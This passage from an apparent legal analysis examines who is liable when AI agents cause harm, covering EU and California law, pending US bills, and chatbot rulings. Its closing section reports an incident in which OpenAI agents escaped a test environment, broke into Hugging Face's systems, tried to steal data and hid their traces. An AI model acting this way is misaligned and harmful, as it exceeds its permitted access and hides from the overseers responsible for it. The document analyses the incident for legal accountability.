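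They call tool providers perhaps the hardest part of the problem of many hands. For high-risk systems, the Act relies on contracts between the system provider and the companies that supply its components. The EU's AI Office can publish template contract terms, but companies don't have to use them. Contracts might work for a tool that the platform provider chose months before launch, but when an agent finds a tool in a marketplace during a task, there is no time to negotiate one.

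### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) lets people injured by defective products claim compensation. It covers products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still covers older ones. Software counts as a product however the customer receives it, except for free open-source software developed outside a commercial activity. The maker of a component, which can be software or a digital service, is also liable if the component made the finished product defective.

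Suppose a family buys an agent to manage its photo archive and asks it to delete pictures older than 24 months. The archive tool that came with the product used to give each picture's age in months but now gives it in days, so the agent deletes everything older than 24 days. Restoring the pictures costs €900. The Directive covers the loss of data that people don't use for professional purposes, so the family could claim the €900.

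The family would have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the loss, but not that anyone was careless. It could claim compensation from the platform provider, as maker of the finished agent. It could also claim from the model provider or the tool provider if that company's component was defective and made the agent defective. Companies liable for the same damage each owe the family the whole sum and can then divide it among themselves. None of them can exclude or limit its liability to the family by contract.

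The Directive also makes it easier for the family to prove its case. If the family presents a plausible case, a court can order the platform provider to disclose relevant records, such as the agent's log. If the provider refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the family shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can try to rebut either presumption.

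The rules are less clear if it was the family that connected the archive tool. The platform provider could then argue that the tool was outside its control. The tool provider could argue that it supplied only information, which the Directive doesn't treat as a product. But a digital service can count as a component if the product needs the service to perform one of its functions and the manufacturer authorised the connection. Courts will have to decide how these definitions apply to tools that an agent calls while it works.

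The retailer couldn't use the Directive to recover its €22,000, because only individuals can claim and the Directive doesn't cover pure economic loss. But the retailer could become a defendant if it substantially modified an agent outside the original maker's control and the modified agent injured someone.

The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people prove negligence in cases involving AI. Among other things, it would have let courts presume, in some cases, a link between a company's fault and an AI system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. Negligence claims therefore still depend on national laws, which differ in how they treat proof and pure economic loss.

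### California's law and three federal bills

Since 1 January 2026, section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code has barred a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The legislature added the section through Assembly Bill No. 316 (2025).

Under the law, the claimant still has to prove negligence or another ground for the claim, and the defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and comparative fault, meaning each side's share of the blame. If the model provider faced a claim over the purchase, it could argue in its defense that the retailer had set no spending limit, but not that the agent had acted on its own. The law might not affect the price tool's provider, since a company that runs an ordinary database may not have developed, modified or used AI.

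Three proposals in Congress would go further. The AI LEAD Act would apply product liability law to AI systems. The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, covers only hacking and would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law. According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

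| Proposal | Who would be liable | Standard | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and in some cases deployers in their place | Lack of reasonable care in design, failure to warn, a broken express promise, or an unreasonably dangerous product | Introduced in September 2025 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Operators and developers of agents that hack | Operators who know that their agent will recklessly cause damage; developers who lack reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that it could hack | Introduced around 1 October 2026 |
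| CLAIM Act | Developers | Strict liability, even if they took reasonable care | Draft released in October 2026 |

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *One Pager* and Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) describe the AI LEAD Act's standards, and the Reason article quotes the bill's test of reasonable care. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) describes the two tests in the Hawley-Murphy bill, which carry criminal and civil liability. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the CLAIM Act's stricter standard.

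None of the three proposals names tool providers as a separate group. A tool provider would be liable under the AI LEAD Act only if its tool were an AI system or the provider counted as a developer or deployer of the agent. The company that changed the units in its price data would probably meet neither condition.

The AI LEAD Act could greatly affect contracts between businesses. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section*, it would make contract terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limited liability under the Act or related state law. A model provider couldn't rely on a cap of 12 months' fees if a court considered it unreasonable. But the summary lists only individuals, classes of individuals and attorneys general as claimants, so a company such as the retailer might not be able to sue under the Act.

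Under the Hawley-Murphy bill, an agent's owner is liable only if it knew about the danger, whereas a developer is liable if it should have known. The "should have known" test gives developers a reason to test for hacking ability. But the bill may also reward owners who avoid finding out what their agents can do. Applying the "should have known" test to both groups would reduce this problem.

Under a strict standard like the one in the CLAIM Act, claimants would not have to argue about what reasonable care requires, but a careful developer might have to pay damages even if an owner had removed the safeguards.

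US politicians have not settled whether to rely on existing liability law or write new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that making creators liable was the best way to guarantee safety, and the White House's former AI adviser David Sacks also prefers existing liability laws to new rules. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reported that Hawley's call for new regulation put him at odds with much of his party and the White House. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) expects the administration's approach to cause conflict over who pays.

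### Rulings about what AI tells people

Courts have more experience with AI that gives false information than with AI that takes harmful actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket, but the airline's policy didn't allow applications after travel. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

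The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia rejected this argument. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

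In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries (Schneier 2026, *AI and Liability*). Google had argued that users could check the information themselves and generally knew not to trust AI blindly. The court treated the summaries as Google's own and called them "above all an expression of Google's business activities". Schneier relates the case to an old distinction between publishers, which choose what they print, and carriers such as phone companies, which aren't liable for what callers say.

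Both rulings weaken defences that an agent's owner might try. If a chatbot isn't a separate legal person, neither is a purchasing agent. The argument that users can check for themselves is even weaker when an agent acts than when it gives information. A passenger can look up a fare policy before buying a ticket, but the retailer's buyer had no chance to check an order that went out 12 seconds after the request.

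Other parts of the reasoning are harder to apply to agents' actions. The Air Canada claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which requires the claimant to have reasonably relied on a false statement. Someone whose files an agent deletes hasn't relied on a statement, so they would need a different kind of claim. The German court could treat a summary as Google's expression because Google wrote and displayed it, but an agent's action also depends on the user's goal and permissions. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a US appeals court regarded the user as the one who accessed the website through the agent.

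In each case, one company also presented the system to the public under its own name. Neither court decided how an owner should share the loss with a model provider or a tool provider. The small-claims decision from British Columbia binds no other court, and the German ruling doesn't bind American judges.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is a harder test. 葉 reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents got out of a test environment, broke into the company's systems, tried to steal data and hid traces of their actions.

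OpenAI publicly acknowledged that the agents were its own, so a claimant wouldn't have to trace them to the company through their accounts or network traffic. This acknowledgement didn't amount to accepting legal liability. *The Times*, which Reed and colleagues cite, reported the company's account on 22 July under a headline stating that a rogue agent had hacked the platform "by itself". In a California civil case, OpenAI couldn't use the argument that the agent acted by itself as a defence.

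Responsibility is easier to divide here than in the purchase. OpenAI had trained the model and was running the test, so it was both model provider and agent owner, and it couldn't blame a careless customer for giving the agents too much access. Any remaining difficulty comes mainly from the law rather than the number of companies.

The main difficulty is intent, which the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires proof of, and no person at OpenAI is known to have decided to attack Hugging Face. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing in September that existing law makes it hard to hold anyone responsible for what an agent does, especially for computer crimes without human intent. Stanciuc reports that Gabriel Weil told Bloomberg an agent might do something criminal by human standards without anyone being legally responsible.

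One way to avoid the problem is to ask whether the same act would have been unlawful if a person had done it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* calls this the fictive approach and warns that it will become harder to apply as agents do things that humans cannot, such as erasing their own memory. It works reasonably well for a break-in, which a human hacker could also commit. But it would show only that the act was of an unlawful kind, and a court would still need a rule that made OpenAI liable for it.

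Weil's remark is too broad if it includes negligence, which doesn't require intent. Hugging Face could argue that a careful developer would have contained its agents better, that their escape was itself evidence of poor containment, and that a developer testing capable agents can foresee that some may reach systems outside the test. OpenAI could reply that it followed usual industry practice and that this escape route was new. Hugging Face would also have to show a loss that the court would compensate, and investigation costs might not qualify, because they could count as pure economic loss.

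Product liability fits less well. Hugging Face hadn't bought or used the agents as a product. The EU directive didn't yet apply in July, and it wouldn't have helped a company anyway.

The Hawley-Murphy bill would treat OpenAI as both operator and developer. To convict it as an operator, prosecutors would have to prove that OpenAI knew its agents would recklessly cause damage, which would be difficult. The test for developers would be easier to meet, because prosecutors would have to show that OpenAI lacked reasonable safeguards and should have known that the agents could hack. Under the CLAIM Act, Hugging Face wouldn't have to prove carelessness. A new criminal law couldn't apply to what happened in July, but it could change how companies run later tests.

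In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) calls for three legal changes to hold AI companies responsible for how their systems behave. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, Rossini (2026) finds that essential gaps remain, especially for model developers.

US authorities have so far focused on evidence and oversight. By August, more than a dozen state attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident, Axios reported. In October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents promptly and repair any harm. According to CBS News, the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that month that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly for documents on safety incidents and other matters.

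Two House bills would set rules for companies without specifying who compensates victims. *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026) describes a proposal from Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler for new security standards. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu) describes the other bill, which would require companies to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve forensic records, including model weights. Such records could help a victim prove negligence if the victim or a court could get access to them.

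The Next Web reported that by mid-October the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contained and tested their models. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a model provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but the money would go to public funds rather than to Hugging Face.

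Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover such tests, because it exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. But the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission could argue that the test became a real-world one when the agents entered another company's systems. OpenAI could reply that the Act defines real-world testing as a deliberate trial to gather data, and that the company never meant its agents to leave the test environment.
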